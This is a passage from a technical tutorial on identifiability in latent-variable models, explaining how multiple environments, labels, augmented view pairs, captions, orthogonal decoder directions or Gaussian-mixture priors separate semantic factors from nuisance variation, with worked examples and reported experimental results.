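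Normal factors with changing mean and variance also satisfy the variability assumption, although Hyvärinen and colleagues write that it excludes them as too simple. The condition fails if the pairs of first and second derivatives of the statistics are proportional. For z and z² these pairs are (1, 0) and (2z, 2), which are never proportional.

Small differences between environments satisfy the theorem's conditions but make estimation harder. If the mean of s in environment 1 were 0.1 instead of 1, the difference in the last column would be 0.1s − 0.005. Solving for s would then multiply any error in estimating that difference by ten.

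Khemakhem and colleagues tested nearly this case, with two normal factors whose means and variances differed across five time segments. The identifiable VAE recovered the factors, but an ordinary VAE did not. They also tested five factors with 40 segments of 1,000 points each, and scored each model by matching every learned factor to a true one and averaging the correlations. The identifiable VAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the factors.

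### When only the means shift

Now suppose that every factor has variance 1 in every environment and only the means of s and v differ. After the 45-degree rotation, the factors are still independent normals with variance 1, and their means become (μ_s + μ_v)/√2 and (μ_v − μ_s)/√2. The rival model therefore fits every environment perfectly, and adding more environments of this kind will never exclude it. Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general version, in which any orthogonal matrix produces such a rival.

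The environments still achieve something. With three environments whose means do not lie on a line, the subtraction gives

(s, v) = A (s′, v′) + c,

so all nonlinear rivals are gone and only linear mixtures remain. Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest linear ICA for this last step. It works if the factors are independent in the pooled data and at most one of them is normal there, which requires the means of s and v to vary independently of each other across environments.

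Changes in variance alone are more useful. Here k = 1 and the statistic is z², so three environments are enough for two factors, and the subtraction gives s² = a s′² + b v′² + c. Since s² is never negative, neither a nor b can be negative. And s² reaches its minimum along a whole curve, because s can be 0 for any v. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at a single point. So one of them is zero, and s depends on only one of the rival's factors.

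### Correlation inside an environment

All these theorems assume that furniture and room are independent within each environment, but a single collection of photographs usually links them. Sun, Wu and colleagues allow for this in the *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, which they present in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (2021). It extends the CSG to several labeled environments. A hidden variable c with R possible values influences both s and v, and the prior in environment e is

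p_e(s, v) = Σ_r p_e(c_r) p_e(s | c_r) p_e(v | c_r).

In their example, c is the time and weather in which a photographer works. A photographer who goes out on sunny mornings mostly photographs dogs on grass, and one who goes out on snowy evenings mostly photographs cats on snow. Animal and background are independent for a given c, but averaging over c makes them dependent.

Within each value of c, the factors follow exponential families. Let s have q_s dimensions with k_s parameters each, and v have q_v dimensions with k_v parameters each. The theorem of Sun and colleagues needs m environments that meet two rank conditions:

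- The m × R matrix of the probabilities p_e(c_r) has rank R. This requires m ≥ R.
- The parameters λ(c_r, e), one list for each combination of c and environment, differ in enough directions. The differences from one reference combination must have full column rank, q_s k_s for the semantic factors and q_v k_v for the variation factors. This requires mR ≥ max(q_s k_s, q_v k_v) + 1.

With five semantic and five variation factors, all normal, the larger product is 10. If c has two values (R = 2), the second condition requires at least six environments. If c has four values (R = 4), the second condition requires only three, but the first condition raises the minimum to four. In slides for the paper, Sun and colleagues state the second condition differently, comparing the values of c only within each environment. Then m(R − 1) must be at least 10, so the minimum is ten environments for R = 2 and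 still four for R = 4. The identifiable VAE would need 21 values of u for the same ten factors.

The count contains a maximum rather than a sum because the labels allow the same environments to serve both s and v. Label and photograph share s but not v, so applying the subtraction to the distribution of labels gives an equation for the statistics of s alone. Subtracting this from the equation for photographs leaves the statistics of v alone. Each semantic and each variation factor is therefore recovered up to order and rescaling, with no mixing between the two groups. Liu and colleagues recover only s, and only as a block.

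This argument requires g to be bijective, which is impossible with categorical labels if s has more than K − 1 dimensions. Sun and colleagues therefore add a theorem for categorical labels and for any sufficiently smooth prior given c. For every tolerance, there is an identifiable model whose data distribution is within that tolerance of the true one in every environment.

This is much weaker than identifiability. The normal model in which only means shift also has identifiable models arbitrarily close to it, because tiny changes in variance between environments are enough to make it identifiable. Yet rotated alternatives to it fit the data perfectly. The approximation also lets the number of parameters k grow without limit, while the rank condition limits k to (mR − 1)/q for a factor group with q dimensions. With a fixed number of environments, the approximating models therefore eventually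 violate the condition meant to make them identifiable. Sun and colleagues name the required number of environments as a possible drawback.

### Three and five environments in simulation

The earlier version of the paper, *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020), reports a test on five artificial data sets, with 20 training runs on each. The team trained the model on three or five environments, keeping the total number of examples the same, and, for comparison, on data pooled from all environments without environment labels. The scores are average correlations between the true factors and their best-matching learned ones.

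| Training data | Semantic factors | Variation factors |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Three environments | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Five environments | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Knowing the environments helped recover both groups of factors, but going from three environments to five improved only the variation factors. This is probably because the labels carry information about s even in pooled data, as in the single-domain theorem of Liu and colleagues, whereas only differences between environments can determine v. The pooled score of 0.71 may reflect mixing among the semantic factors rather than leakage of information about the room into s, since either would lower the correlation.

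The simulation doesn't test the rank condition. Sun and colleagues drew c from a normal distribution, so c did not take a finite number R of values, and they did not compare sets of environments that meet the condition with sets that violate it. In the published version, they repeated the test with 100 runs and again found that five environments worked better than three. Accuracy on real photographs also rose with the number of environments.

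### Changing one factor at a time

A laboratory or photo studio can create environments on purpose through an *intervention* on a factor, which replaces the process that sets the factor's value and leaves all other processes unchanged. For example, a studio might pick furniture at random from a list and then choose the room for each piece in the usual way.

Suppose the studio does this twice, with two different lists, so that s has density p_a(s) in one environment and p_b(s) in the other. The distribution of rooms for each piece of furniture, p(v | s), is the same in both. Subtracting the log-densities of a photograph in the two environments gives

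log p_a(s) − log p_b(s),

since everything that involves the room or the decoder cancels. If this difference increases steadily with s, a rival that also treats the two environments as interventions on its own s′ must have an s that is a function of s′ alone. Two environments then recover s up to rescaling, however many factors describe the room and however strongly they correlate with the furniture. Doing the same for every factor takes 2n environments. This holds even when the factors cause one another, because an intervention cuts the influence of a factor's usual causes.

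Identifying only one concept therefore takes far fewer environments than the general theorems suggest. If s consists of q normally distributed numbers and the environments change only their means and variances, the subtraction involves 2q statistics, so 2q + 1 environments are enough. If only the means change, q + 1 are enough. The remaining linear mixture does not harm classification, because it mixes the numbers within s but contains nothing about the room.

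For furniture described by five numbers and rooms described by five, the counts compare as follows.

| What differs between environments | Sufficient number | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances of all ten normal factors | 21 | Order and scale |
| Variances of all ten | 11 | Order and scale |
| Means of all ten | 11 | A linear mixture of furniture and room |
| Two interventions on each factor | 20 | Scale |
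| Means and variances of the five furniture factors | 11 | Order and scale within s; v not recovered |
| Means of the five furniture factors | 6 | A linear mixture within s; v not recovered |

The lower rows depend on knowing what changed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states the general requirement that a model using differences between environments has to specify what changes and what stays the same. A wrong specification can go unnoticed. Let s and v be independent standard normals in one environment, and let the mean of s rise by 1 and the mean of v by 0.2 in another. The log-densities then differ by s + 0.2v − 0.52. An analyst who believes that only the furniture changed will take s + 0.2v as the semantic factor. After rescaling, this model fits both environments perfectly, because the orthogonal factor, v − 0.2s, is normal with the same mean in both.

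### Results from 2026

Recent work reduces the number of environments by assuming more about the factors or the decoder.

*Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies environments in which several factors change at once and nobody knows which ones. Under its model assumptions, about log d environments are enough to determine d factors and the decoder up to order and scale, along with the causal graph among the factors and which factors changed in each environment. The paper also notes that any method needs at least on the order of log d environments, even if it sees every factor and knows every intervention.

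A counting argument makes the logarithm plausible. Each factor has a pattern of changes across environments, such as "changed, unchanged, changed", and two factors with the same pattern would always change together. Three environments allow eight patterns, so up to eight factors can each have their own, and ten environments allow 1,024. For the model with 150 hidden dimensions, eight environments would allow enough patterns, while the variability assumption requires 301. The smaller number is enough only if the interventions change different groups of factors, and only within the paper's model, whereas the theorem based on the variability assumption allows any smooth invertible decoder.

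In *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026), the number of environments needed does not depend on the number of factors. The paper considers observed variables that influence one another without cycles, each determined by its causes and its own hidden noise term, through causal mechanisms that are the same in all environments. It proves that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, are enough to identify the causal graph and the function that turns the noise terms into the observations.

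Three environments are enough because the causal order restricts the decoder. When the observed variables are put in causal order, the decoder has the same triangular form that gave strong identifiability under a fixed prior, but here the order is unknown and has to be inferred from the environments. Measurements of an economy or a cell might fit such a model. The pixels of a photograph don't cause one another, so the result does not apply to photographs of desks and beds.

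### Variation across environments and within one

Most of these theorems assume from the start that every piece of furniture appears in varied rooms, so having several environments does not remove that requirement. If s and v are independent given u, then p(s, v | u) = p(s | u) p(v | u). Any furniture and any room that occur in an environment therefore also occur together there, which is full support within each environment. In the Latent Causal Invariant Model, the same is true for each value of c. The bounded-prior condition requires a desk in a bedroom, and under these assumptions that combination is present in every environment, though it may be rare.

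Variation within one environment allows labels to identify s as a block, even if s and v are correlated. Differences between environments can separate individual factors and recover v, even without labels, but the theorems then restrict how the factors may depend on one another. Sun and colleagues say their conclusion is stronger than the single-domain model's because they use additional domains and assume an exponential family. Domain variability is a weaker condition, requiring only that the environments reveal any mixing of s and v.

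Pooling turns variation between sources into variation within a single dataset. Suppose that 10% of the furniture in one source stands in an unusual room, and 90% does in another source of equal size. In the pooled data the share is 50%, so the room no longer predicts the furniture. Both sources have the same decoder and labelling function, so the pooled photographs follow a single CSG with an averaged prior, and the theorem of Liu and colleagues can be applied to them directly. However, pooling discards the record of which source each photograph came from, and so loses the information that determines v.

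Pooling also helps when neither source has full support. Let v = s exactly in one source and v = −s in the other, with labels y = 2s + ν. A model that predicts the label from the room fits the first source perfectly but predicts the wrong sign for every photograph in the second, so the two sources together exclude it. But the pooled photographs lie only on the lines v = s and v = −s, so they don't constrain how a rival model treats combinations of furniture and room off those lines. If all sources have v = s and differ only in how many desks and beds they contain, the model that uses the room fits them all, however many there are.

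## Can semantics and variation be separated without labels?

Labels identify which photographs show the same kind of furniture. Two photographs of one desk in different rooms give similar information without labels, since whatever differs between them cannot be the desk. If no such pairs exist, a program can make them by *data augmentation*, which alters a photograph in ways that should preserve its meaning, such as cropping it or distorting its colours. Separating semantics from variation is harder without pairs, when the only information besides the photographs is which source each one came from.

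### Pairs that share the semantic factor

The central theorems on pairs come from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. In their model, the same decoder and the same semantic factor produce both photographs:

x = f(s, v),  x̃ = f(s, ṽ).

The variation factor may depend on s in any way. The theorems need four conditions:

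- The decoder f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The prior p(s, v) is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
- Every dimension of v changes in some of the pairs, alone or together with others.
- When some dimensions change, their new values have positive density throughout an open neighbourhood of the old values.

Pairs then identify s as a block, meaning that ŝ = h(s) for some invertible function h. The prior must have full support, as it did with labels, but its log-density and derivatives don't have to be bounded.

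The last condition excludes pairs that change v too regularly. Suppose v is the horizontal position of the desk, measured from the centre of the picture, and the only augmentation is a mirror image, so ṽ = −v. Then v² is the same in both pictures, and a model can learn ŝ = s + v² in place of s. Similarly, if the augmentation always brightens the wall (v₁) and the floor (v₂) by the same amount, v₁ − v₂ never changes, so ŝ can include it too. Random changes that can go in any direction rule out both cases.

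The proof works by contradiction. Write Φ_S(s, v) for the learned semantic factor of the photograph f(s, v).

1. A model that fits the pairs gives both views the same semantic factor, so Φ_S(s, v) = Φ_S(s, ṽ) with probability 1.
2. Suppose that Φ_S depends on some dimension of v, so that its derivative in that dimension is not zero at some point (s*, v*). The derivative is continuous, so Φ_S rises or falls strictly in a small interval around that point. Two views that differ only in this dimension, one just above the point and one just below, get different semantic factors.
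3. Since Φ_S is continuous, the two values still differ after small changes to s and to the other dimensions of v. The mismatch therefore covers a whole open region of combinations (s, v, ṽ).
4. The conditions on the prior and on the changes give this region positive probability, which contradicts step 1.

For example, the earlier alternative s′ = s + αv differs by α(ṽ − v) between the two views, so a single pair with different rooms rules it out. Pairs also avoid the limit that the number of classes puts on s, because they preserve every feature that the two photographs share, including those that no annotator would name.

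### Three ways to learn from pairs

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this result for three training methods, which differ in how they reach step 1 and in how they keep the encoder from discarding information.

The most direct method fits a generative model to the joint distribution of x and x̃. The model has a shared block and a changing block by construction, so step 1 holds if the fit is perfect. But such models are hard to train on complex images.

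An encoder is a network that maps a photograph to its factors without generating images. If the encoder is invertible, it is enough to minimise the average squared distance between ŝ(x) and ŝ(x̃). The true inverse f⁻¹ makes this distance zero, so every minimiser must too. Without invertibility, an encoder could reach zero by giving every photograph the same output. But invertibility strongly constrains the architecture, and most practical systems do not use invertible networks.

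The last method drops invertibility. The encoder has as many outputs as s has dimensions, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

E|ŝ(x) − ŝ(x̃)|² − H(ŝ(x)),

where H is the differential entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs spread. A constant output has entropy −∞, so the encoder cannot collapse. The highest possible entropy is 0, which only the uniform distribution reaches.

The proof has to show that some encoder gives equal outputs for the two views and a uniform output distribution. Darmois's construction, which earlier produced false factors from raw data, gives such an encoder. When applied to s alone, its outputs are uniform and depend only on s, so it reaches the minimum of 0. Every other minimiser must then also give equal and uniform outputs, and the argument by contradiction shows that it depends only on s. A further result shows that a smooth map between two such densities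 is one-to-one, so h is invertible.

This objective closely resembles *contrastive learning*, a common way to train image encoders that pulls together the outputs for two views of one image and pushes apart the outputs for different images. With an unlimited number of other images for comparison, the pushing acts like the entropy term. The theorem therefore offers an explanation of why contrastive learning produces useful representations without labels.

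### The simulation

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the last method on artificial data with five semantic and five variation dimensions, all normally distributed, and a small random network as the decoder. They predicted the true factors from ŝ by regression. R² is the share of the factors' variance that the regression explains, and each row is an average over three runs.

| Chance that each dimension of v changes | Correlation within s and within v | v depends on s | R² for s | R² for v |
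|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered s in every setting. In the last row, v is a linear function of s plus noise, so an encoder that recovers s perfectly can also predict much of v, just as someone who knows that a photograph shows a desk can guess that the room is a workspace. A high score for v in that row is therefore compatible with the theorem.

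The 0.37 in the row above has a different cause, because v does not depend on s there. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute it to spare capacity in the encoder. Correlated semantic dimensions carry less information than five independent ones, so three outputs were almost enough to capture them, and the encoder used the rest for v, which raises the entropy. In the theorem's ideal case the encoder would not do this, since correlated factors still fill five dimensions, so the score reflects a real departure from the theorem in a finite experiment. The encoder also used spare outputs for v when it had more outputs than s has dimensions. When it had fewer, it learned a mixture of some of the semantic factors.

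### Causal3DIdent

Real augmentations act on pixels and may not change the hidden factors as the theorem requires. To examine this, von Kügelgen and colleagues built *Causal3DIdent*, a set of rendered images of seven kinds of object, including teapots, hares and dragons. The object's position, rotation and colour depend on its kind and partly on the surroundings. Hares, for instance, tend to take the colours of the background and the spotlight.

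A contrastive encoder with eight outputs was trained on views from ordinary augmentations. For comparison, views were also made by changing a hidden factor and rendering the scene again. The score for object type is the accuracy of a simple classifier, where chance is 0.14. The other scores are R².

| How the views differ | Kind of object | Object position | Background colour | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
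| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| New colours, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| New rotation, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

Both views show the same kind of object in every row, so the theorem predicts that the encoder will always recover it. The encoder did so when the scenes were rendered again, but not with crops alone or colour distortion alone. With small crops, it captured the background colour perfectly and none of the other measured factors. Cropping leaves the background colour unchanged, and that colour is mostly enough to match the two views. Colour distortion removes this shortcut and crops remove position as a shortcut,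 so using both forces the encoder to rely on the object.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Colour distortion creates colour combinations that the renderer could never produce. This introduces new factors, and the encoder may pick up whatever is constant in those instead of the object. Augmentations also tend to change several factors in a correlated way, such as always brightening the wall and floor together. Finally, real training uses finite data and may stop short of the best solution.

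When only the colours change, both views have the same rotation, so rotation should belong to s and, by the theorem, the encoder should keep all of s. Yet the encoder's rotation score was 0.30, hardly more than the 0.28 it reached when the rotation itself changed. Each kind of object has a typical rotation, so the kind alone could explain a score of about this size. The encoder seems to have kept the kind of object and dropped the remaining information about rotation. Some of that information was still present one layer before the output, where the score was about 0.7.

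The choice of augmentations also determines which factors count as semantic. If a disease shows in the colour of tissue, training with colour distortion treats that symptom as variation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore advise particular care in medical imaging.

### Captions as the second view

A caption can serve as the second view of a photograph. Models such as CLIP learn from image-caption pairs with a contrastive objective, but captions rarely describe everything in the image and are sometimes wrong. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows what such models can learn from imperfect captions.

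In their model, the semantic factors and image-specific factors, such as camera noise, together determine the image. A separate decoder generates the caption from some of the semantic factors and from caption-specific factors, such as grammar. The caption can misrepresent the image in two ways. Under *selection bias*, it omits some semantic factors, for example giving an object's colour and shape but not its size. Under *perturbation bias*, it sometimes misstates them, for example calling a black cat red. The semantic factors may depend on one another in any way.

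Their theorem uses the same kind of objective as the third method of von Kügelgen and colleagues, with one encoder for images and one for text. If each encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are factors that the captions neither omit nor misstate, training identifies those factors as a block and excludes all others. More data doesn't recover the omitted factors. If captions say "a desk" whatever the room, the learned representation contains the desk and not the room, but if they say "an office desk" and "a bedroom desk", the room becomes part of the semantic factor.

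The requirement on the number of outputs matters most when errors are rare. Suppose that captions misstate the colour of 1% of desks. With exactly the required number of outputs, the theorem implies that the encoder excludes colour completely. With one more output, the training objective would favour encoding colour, since this adds entropy and only slightly reduces agreement between the two views.

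Cai and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with ten semantic factors. When the factors were independent, R² was close to 1 for those that the captions reported faithfully and close to 0 for the rest. When the factors were correlated, the encoder could partly predict the rest from the faithfully reported ones, as happened with the variation factors in the earlier simulation.

Two sets of images gave similar results. The first was photographs of objects taken under controlled conditions, with captions that Cai and colleagues generated from templates. They omitted up to four of five semantic factors, or replaced them with wrong values 90% of the time. The representations scored 0 (where 1 is perfect prediction) for the omitted and replaced factors and at least 0.8 for those described correctly. On the second set, Causal3DIdent, only the object's shape was predictable when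 the captions mentioned only shape. When they also gave its horizontal and vertical position, its colour became partly predictable too, because the factors depend on one another in that data set. Since all these captions came from templates, the experiments confirm the theorem under its own assumptions but are weaker evidence about captions that people write, where errors and omissions vary from one picture to the next.

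### Environments without pairs

The furniture shop's catalogue and the estate agent's listings contain no two photographs of the same desk. A model can still use both sources under the strong assumption that s has the same distribution in each and only the distribution of v differs. If half the photographs in the catalogue but only a third of those in the listings show desks, the distribution of s differs too, and the theorems in this part do not apply.

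A model built on this premise must give ŝ the same distribution in every environment. Whether this is enough to prevent ŝ from depending on the room depends on how much the environments differ. If a set A of combinations of s and v has positive probability in every environment, *domain variability* requires at least two environments to give A different probabilities, unless A consists of certain furniture in every possible room. The two environments can be different for each set.

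Domain variability identifies the shared block s. Let B be any set of values of ŝ, and let A be the set of all pairs (s, v) for which ŝ falls in B. Since ŝ has the same distribution in every environment, A has the same probability in each. By domain variability, A must then consist of certain values of s, each paired with every possible value of v, so whether ŝ falls in B depends only on s. This holds for every B, so ŝ is a function of s alone.

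Suppose, for example, that s is standard normal in both the catalogue and the listings, and that v has variance 1 and mean −1 in the catalogue and 1 in the listings. The rival s + αv then has mean −α in the catalogue and α in the listings, so its mean matches that of s in both only if α = 0.

Kong and colleagues used this condition in a 2022 paper on domain adaptation, the task of transferring a classifier to a new environment. According to *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024), the 2022 result also assumes that all the individual factors in s and v are independent within each environment, and that there are at least 2d + 1 environments for a variation factor with d dimensions. Ng and colleagues call the independence assumption restrictive and say it limits the use of such methods on real data.

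Shrestha and Fu weaken both assumptions. They require only that s as a whole be independent of v as a whole, and they need as few as two environments. They constrain the learned model so that ŝ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of v̂ within each. They prove that, under domain variability, ŝ is then an invertible function of s, and v̂ is an invertible function of v.

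Their second theorem also removes the need to know how many dimensions s and v have. A model with too many dimensions can make ŝ a constant and put the whole photograph into v̂. This trivial solution is allowed because a constant has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of everything. Shrestha and Fu therefore add a third requirement, that v̂ must have as few non-zero entries as possible. Information about the furniture would take up extra entries in v̂, so the requirement keeps it in ŝ. The theorem needs only that each block of the model have at least as many dimensions as the true block, and that the density be positive and finite.

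They implemented the idea with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The GAN used 384 dimensions for s and 128 for v. A penalty approximated the requirement of few non-zero entries. On AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces whose three environments were cats, dogs and wild animals, the shared factor was pose and the variation factor was breed. Without the penalty, new values of ŝ hardly changed the pose, as expected under the trivial solution.

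Shrestha and Fu measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between images with the same ŝ and different v̂. On AFHQ their model scored 0.50, against 0.16 for a model by Xie and colleagues (2023) that assumes independent individual factors. On CelebA-HQ, a face dataset whose environments are men and women, the scores were 0.36 and 0.07. Image quality was about the same for both models. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) retrained both models for *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* and found a smaller difference. Shrestha and Fu's model scored 0.40 against 0.34 on AFHQ, but Xie and colleagues' model was slightly ahead on CelebA-HQ, with 0.28 against 0.26.

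### Rivals that no environment exposes

Taken literally, domain variability cannot hold with finitely many environments and a continuous v. In the example with means −1 and 1, the rooms with v above 1 or below −1 have a probability of about 0.52 in both environments, because the two distributions are mirror images. The set of all furniture in these rooms therefore has the same probability in both, although it does not include every room. A theorem of Lyapunov extends this to any finite number of environments by guaranteeing a set of rooms with a probability of exactly one half in each.

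The proof needs the condition only for sets that some rival model can produce, but some rivals produce sets that violate it. In the example, v² has the same distribution in both environments, so ŝ = s + v² does too. Together with v̂ = v, it gives an invertible model that fits every photograph. A third environment in which v has mean 0 would rule out this rival.

Requiring ŝ and v̂ to be independent, as Shrestha and Fu do, also excludes the solution ŝ = s + v². With independent blocks, the ratio between a photograph's densities in the two environments depends only on v̂. The true ratio is e^(2v), so v̂ must be v on another scale. Since s + v² is not independent of v, it cannot be ŝ.

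Independence no longer helps if s has two dimensions. Let s consist of the height and width of the desk, both standard normal and independent of the room, and let the rival turn them by an angle of v:

ŝ₁ = s₁ cos v − s₂ sin v,  ŝ₂ = s₁ sin v + s₂ cos v,  v̂ = v.

For every room, ŝ is a pair of independent standard normals. It therefore has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of v̂, and a decoder that rotates the pair back reproduces all the photographs. But ŝ₁ is the height when v = 0 and the negative of the width when v = π/2. Adding more environments never rules out this alternative, however much their rooms differ. The alternative also satisfies the stricter assumption that all the individual factors are independent. The construction of Locatello and colleagues gives similar alternatives for other distributions of s if the angle is allowed to depend on v.

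These cases do not contradict the theorems, because none of them meets the theorems' condition. But matching distributions across environments cannot by itself guarantee that a semantic factor with several dimensions is unaffected by the room. Pairs and labels both help rule out the rotation, because two views of one desk in different rooms get different values of ŝ, and a score such as 2s₁ cannot be computed from ŝ alone. Experiments with unpaired data may succeed partly because of the training process, since a network has no particular reason to learn a decoder that undoes a room-dependent rotation.

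### Orthogonal directions instead of independence

Independence between s and v is unrealistic when desks usually stand in workspaces. Timilsina and colleagues replace it with a condition on the decoder, which they call *content-style differential independence*. Let J_s be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to s. Its columns show how each pixel changes when the furniture changes slightly. Let J_v be the same for the room. The condition requires every column of J_s to be orthogonal to every column of J_v at every point:

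J_sᵀ J_v = 0.

Two changes that affect different pixels, such as repainting a distant wall and thickening the legs of a desk, are always orthogonal. But light from one side may change the shading of a desk much as a slight tilt of its top would, and then the two directions are not orthogonal. The orthogonality condition does not limit how strongly the prior links furniture and room. It is a version of the independent mechanism analysis mentioned earlier, applied to blocks of factors.

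The learned model must reproduce the distribution of photographs in every environment, using the same distribution of ŝ throughout, and its decoder f′ must satisfy the same orthogonality condition. The main theorem shows that domain variability gives ŝ = h(s), by the argument above, and that v̂ = k(v) with k invertible if the true decoder also has orthogonal blocks and the columns of J_v are linearly independent.

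The proof of the second part starts from f(s, v) = f′(h(s), k(s, v)), where v̂ may still depend on both factors.

1. Differentiate with respect to v. Since h(s) does not change, J_v = J′_v ∂k/∂v, where J′_v belongs to f′. The room therefore moves the pixels within the same set of directions in both models.
2. Differentiate with respect to s:

   J_s = J′_v ∂k/∂s + J′_s ∂h/∂s.

3. Keep only the part of each term that lies along the room's directions. The left side vanishes because the true decoder has orthogonal blocks, and the last term vanishes because the learned one does. This leaves J′_v ∂k/∂s = 0.
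4. The columns of J′_v are linearly independent, so ∂k/∂s = 0 and v̂ does not depend on the furniture.

The theorem does not use orthogonality to recover s, but orthogonality also affects that recovery by excluding the rotating rival model. When v̂ changes and ŝ stays fixed, that model's decoder has to change the height and width too, so its room directions overlap with its furniture directions.

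It does not exclude every rival, though. Suppose that the photograph consists of the two clean measurements s and v, and let v again have mean −1 in one environment and 1 in the other. The rival

ŝ = s + v²,  v̂ = v e^(−2s)

is invertible, has orthogonal directions everywhere and gives ŝ the same distribution in both environments. Only the dependence between ŝ and v̂ gives it away, and this method deliberately allows such dependence.

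### When the directions are not quite orthogonal

Real decoders will rarely meet the condition exactly. Timilsina and colleagues therefore let the smallest angle between the two sets of directions fall short of 90 degrees by up to ξ. They prove that s is still recovered as a block, since that part never relied on orthogonality. But v̂ can now contain some of the furniture, up to

‖∂v̂/∂s‖ ≤ sin ξ · ‖J_s‖ / σ_min(J′_v).

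Here ‖J_s‖ is the largest change in the photograph per unit change in s, and σ_min(J′_v) is the smallest change per unit change in v̂. The leak is therefore larger when the angle is larger, when the furniture affects the photograph more strongly, or when some dimension of v̂ hardly affects the photograph.

The bound can be exact, as in a photograph described by two measurements, x₁ = s + v sin ξ and x₂ = v cos ξ. The directions of s and v are 90° − ξ apart. A model constrained to orthogonal directions learns ŝ = s and v̂ = v + s sin ξ. For ξ = 10°, v̂ = v + 0.17s, and the coefficient of s matches the bound of 0.17.

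The angle depends on how the pixels are measured. With x₁ = s + v and x₂ = s − v, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Doubling x₂ turns them into (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are not orthogonal. The same scene could therefore satisfy the condition in one colour encoding and violate it in another.

### Experiments with the orthogonality condition

For an image with many thousands of pixels, computing J_s and J_v in full is too expensive. Timilsina and colleagues estimate the overlap from a few random vectors in pixel space, each of which takes one backward pass through the generator. They then add this penalty to the training loss of a GAN:

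‖J_vᵀ J_s‖² / (‖J_s‖² ‖J_v‖²).

The denominator keeps the generator from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its derivatives. ŝ and v̂ share part of their random input so that the two factors can be correlated.

A controlled test used handwritten digits in two environments, one with coloured digits and the other with coloured backgrounds. The colour depended on the digit, with each digit having seven favoured colours (about 13% of its images each) and three others (about 2% each). When the researchers fixed v̂ and varied ŝ, their model drew different digits in a consistent style. Neither the model with independent blocks nor their own model without the penalty did this.

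They also used photographs for *translation*, which combines the ŝ of an image from one environment with the v̂ of an image from another. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. For diversity, higher is better. StarGANv2 is built only for translation.

| Model | FID, AFHQ | Diversity, AFHQ | FID, CelebA-HQ | Diversity, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | 7.1 | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.31 |
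| Independent blocks | 10.5 | 0.41 | 24.6 | 0.28 |
| Independent individual factors | 17.6 | 0.37 | 19.7 | 0.20 |
| StarGANv2 | 15.0 | 0.36 | 14.3 | 0.31 |

These scores measure the quality and variety of the images, not whether ŝ and v̂ match the true factors. The example images give more direct evidence of this. When v̂ was fixed and the pose changed, the model without the penalty generated a tiger and then a leopard, while the model with the penalty kept generating the same fox. The model with independent individual factors gave dogs the ears of the cats whose pose it had used, so its shared factor contained some information about species.

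In AFHQ, the environment is the species, so the species belongs to v and only the pose is left for s. Someone who wanted to recognise animals would therefore need the variation factor v rather than the semantic factor s.

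## What can replace variation in the data?

Labels, environments and pairs all add information to the photographs. A researcher with a single unlabelled collection can instead rule out alternative models by restricting the decoder or the prior. The orthogonality condition on the decoder was one such restriction, though it still relied on several environments. Other restrictions work with one data source. As with environments, someone still has to look at the pictures to tell which factor is semantic.

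### Clusters in the prior

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts both the prior and the decoder. The prior is a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of several normal distributions, such as one cluster for desks in workspaces and another for beds in bedrooms. The decoder is piecewise linear, so it divides the space of factors into regions and is linear plus a constant within each. Many neural networks have this form. The learner doesn't need to know how many clusters there are or which cluster a photograph comes from.

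Two such models that fit the same data have priors that differ only by a linear map and a shift. The argument is short:

1. Take a small patch of photographs that each model generates from a single linear piece.
2. A linear map turns a Gaussian mixture into another Gaussian mixture, so within the patch both models give the density of a Gaussian mixture.
3. Such a density is so smooth that its values on a small patch determine it everywhere. The two mixtures agree on the patch, so they agree everywhere, and a linear map connects the two priors.

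The proof fails if the decoder folds the latent space so that every patch of the data comes from more than one latent region. For example, with the decoder f(z) = |z|, latent clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3.

The remaining linear map can still mix the room into the semantic factor. To rule this out, Kivva and colleagues assume that the factors are independent within each cluster and that, between at least one pair of clusters, each factor's variance changes by a different ratio. The clusters then rule out the 45-degree rotation, as two environments with different variances did for a linear decoder, but the clusters don't need labels. With a single normal cluster, the rotation remains possible, so an ordinary VAE with a piecewise-linear decoder rules out only nonlinear alternatives.

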